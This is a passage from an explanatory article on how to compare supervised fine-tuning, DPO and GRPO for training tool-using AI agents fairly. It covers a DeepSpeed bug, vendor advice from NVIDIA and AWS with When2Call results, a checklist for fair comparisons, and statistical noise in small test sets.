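When done properly, supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO averaged 57.0 on six mathematics tests, compared with 53.2 for the best mixed method. On three tests outside mathematics, the same mixed method scored higher, at 62.5 to 59.9. Limozin and colleagues acknowledge that a mixed stage might also help after proper supervised fine-tuning, though nobody had tested this.

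The lesson also applies to comparisons with preference training, although none of these competing methods was DPO. The DeepSpeed bug dates from September 2024 and also affected other popular training tools. A study that trained its supervised baseline with faulty code and its preferred method with different code could report a gain that doesn't exist.

### Advice from toolmakers

Official guidance on using DPO for agents conflicts. NVIDIA's *Training Approaches* recommends supervised fine-tuning for format and style, DPO for safety, tone and style, and GRPO for tasks with checkable results. It describes DPO as less effective for agents that need several steps of reasoning and tool use, because DPO learns from fixed pairs and can't discover new strategies. That objection is fair when the pairs are fixed, but not when they are refreshed.

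Amazon Web Services' *Improve your agent's tool-calling accuracy with SFT and DPO* is more favourable and recommends using both methods in sequence. It reports accuracy on When2Call, which tests how well a model chooses between calling a tool, asking a question and declining.

| Model | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 47.6 | 56.1 | 62.0 |
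| Qwen3, 1.7B | 41.6 | 60.4 | 71.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 46.5 | 53.4 | 62.7 |

The gains from DPO are substantial, but the DPO stage also added 9,000 new examples and more training. AWS did not report results for a model trained simply to imitate the preferred responses in those examples. The test also scores one decision at a time, so these results don't contradict NVIDIA's advice about longer tasks. Chen and Yuille's results on τ-bench are a stronger challenge to that advice, since their form of DPO roughly matched GRPO there.

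Both companies have a commercial interest in the answer. NVIDIA sells the processors that reinforcement learning uses in large numbers, and AWS rents out the training service used in its example. Neither has much reason to recommend only improving 500 demonstrations by hand.

### What a fair comparison needs

A developer choosing between methods, or reading a paper that claims one is better, can check a few things:

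- Both methods should have access to the same data. If DPO gets new pairs, the supervised baseline should also train on the preferred outputs. If one method samples the agent 16 times per task, the other should be able to use those attempts.
- Both should have the same computing budget, including discarded attempts, teacher outputs and the cost of running a judge.
- The supervised baseline needs its own search over learning rates, training lengths and checkpoints. Running it in a second training program can expose bugs like the one in DeepSpeed.
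- The report should state exactly how the test differs from the training data, and give a separate score for each kind of change. For the refund agent, new customers, renamed tools and tools with altered functions are three different tests.
- The developer should choose settings and checkpoints on tasks that don't appear in the final test.

Results can also vary widely between reinforcement learning algorithms. On Wang and Ammanabrolu's simplest text games, the same small model reached 88% with PPO and 18% with GRPO, so a poor result with one algorithm is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

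A small test can also make it hard to tell whether one agent is better. If two refund agents each attempt 100 test tasks and succeed on 60% and 70%, the 10-point difference has a standard error of about 6.7 points, assuming independent results, so chance could easily produce a gap that large. With 400 tasks the standard error falls to about 3.4 points, and giving both agents the same tasks and comparing their results task by task usually reduces it further. Training each agent several times is also necessary, because a larger test doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs.
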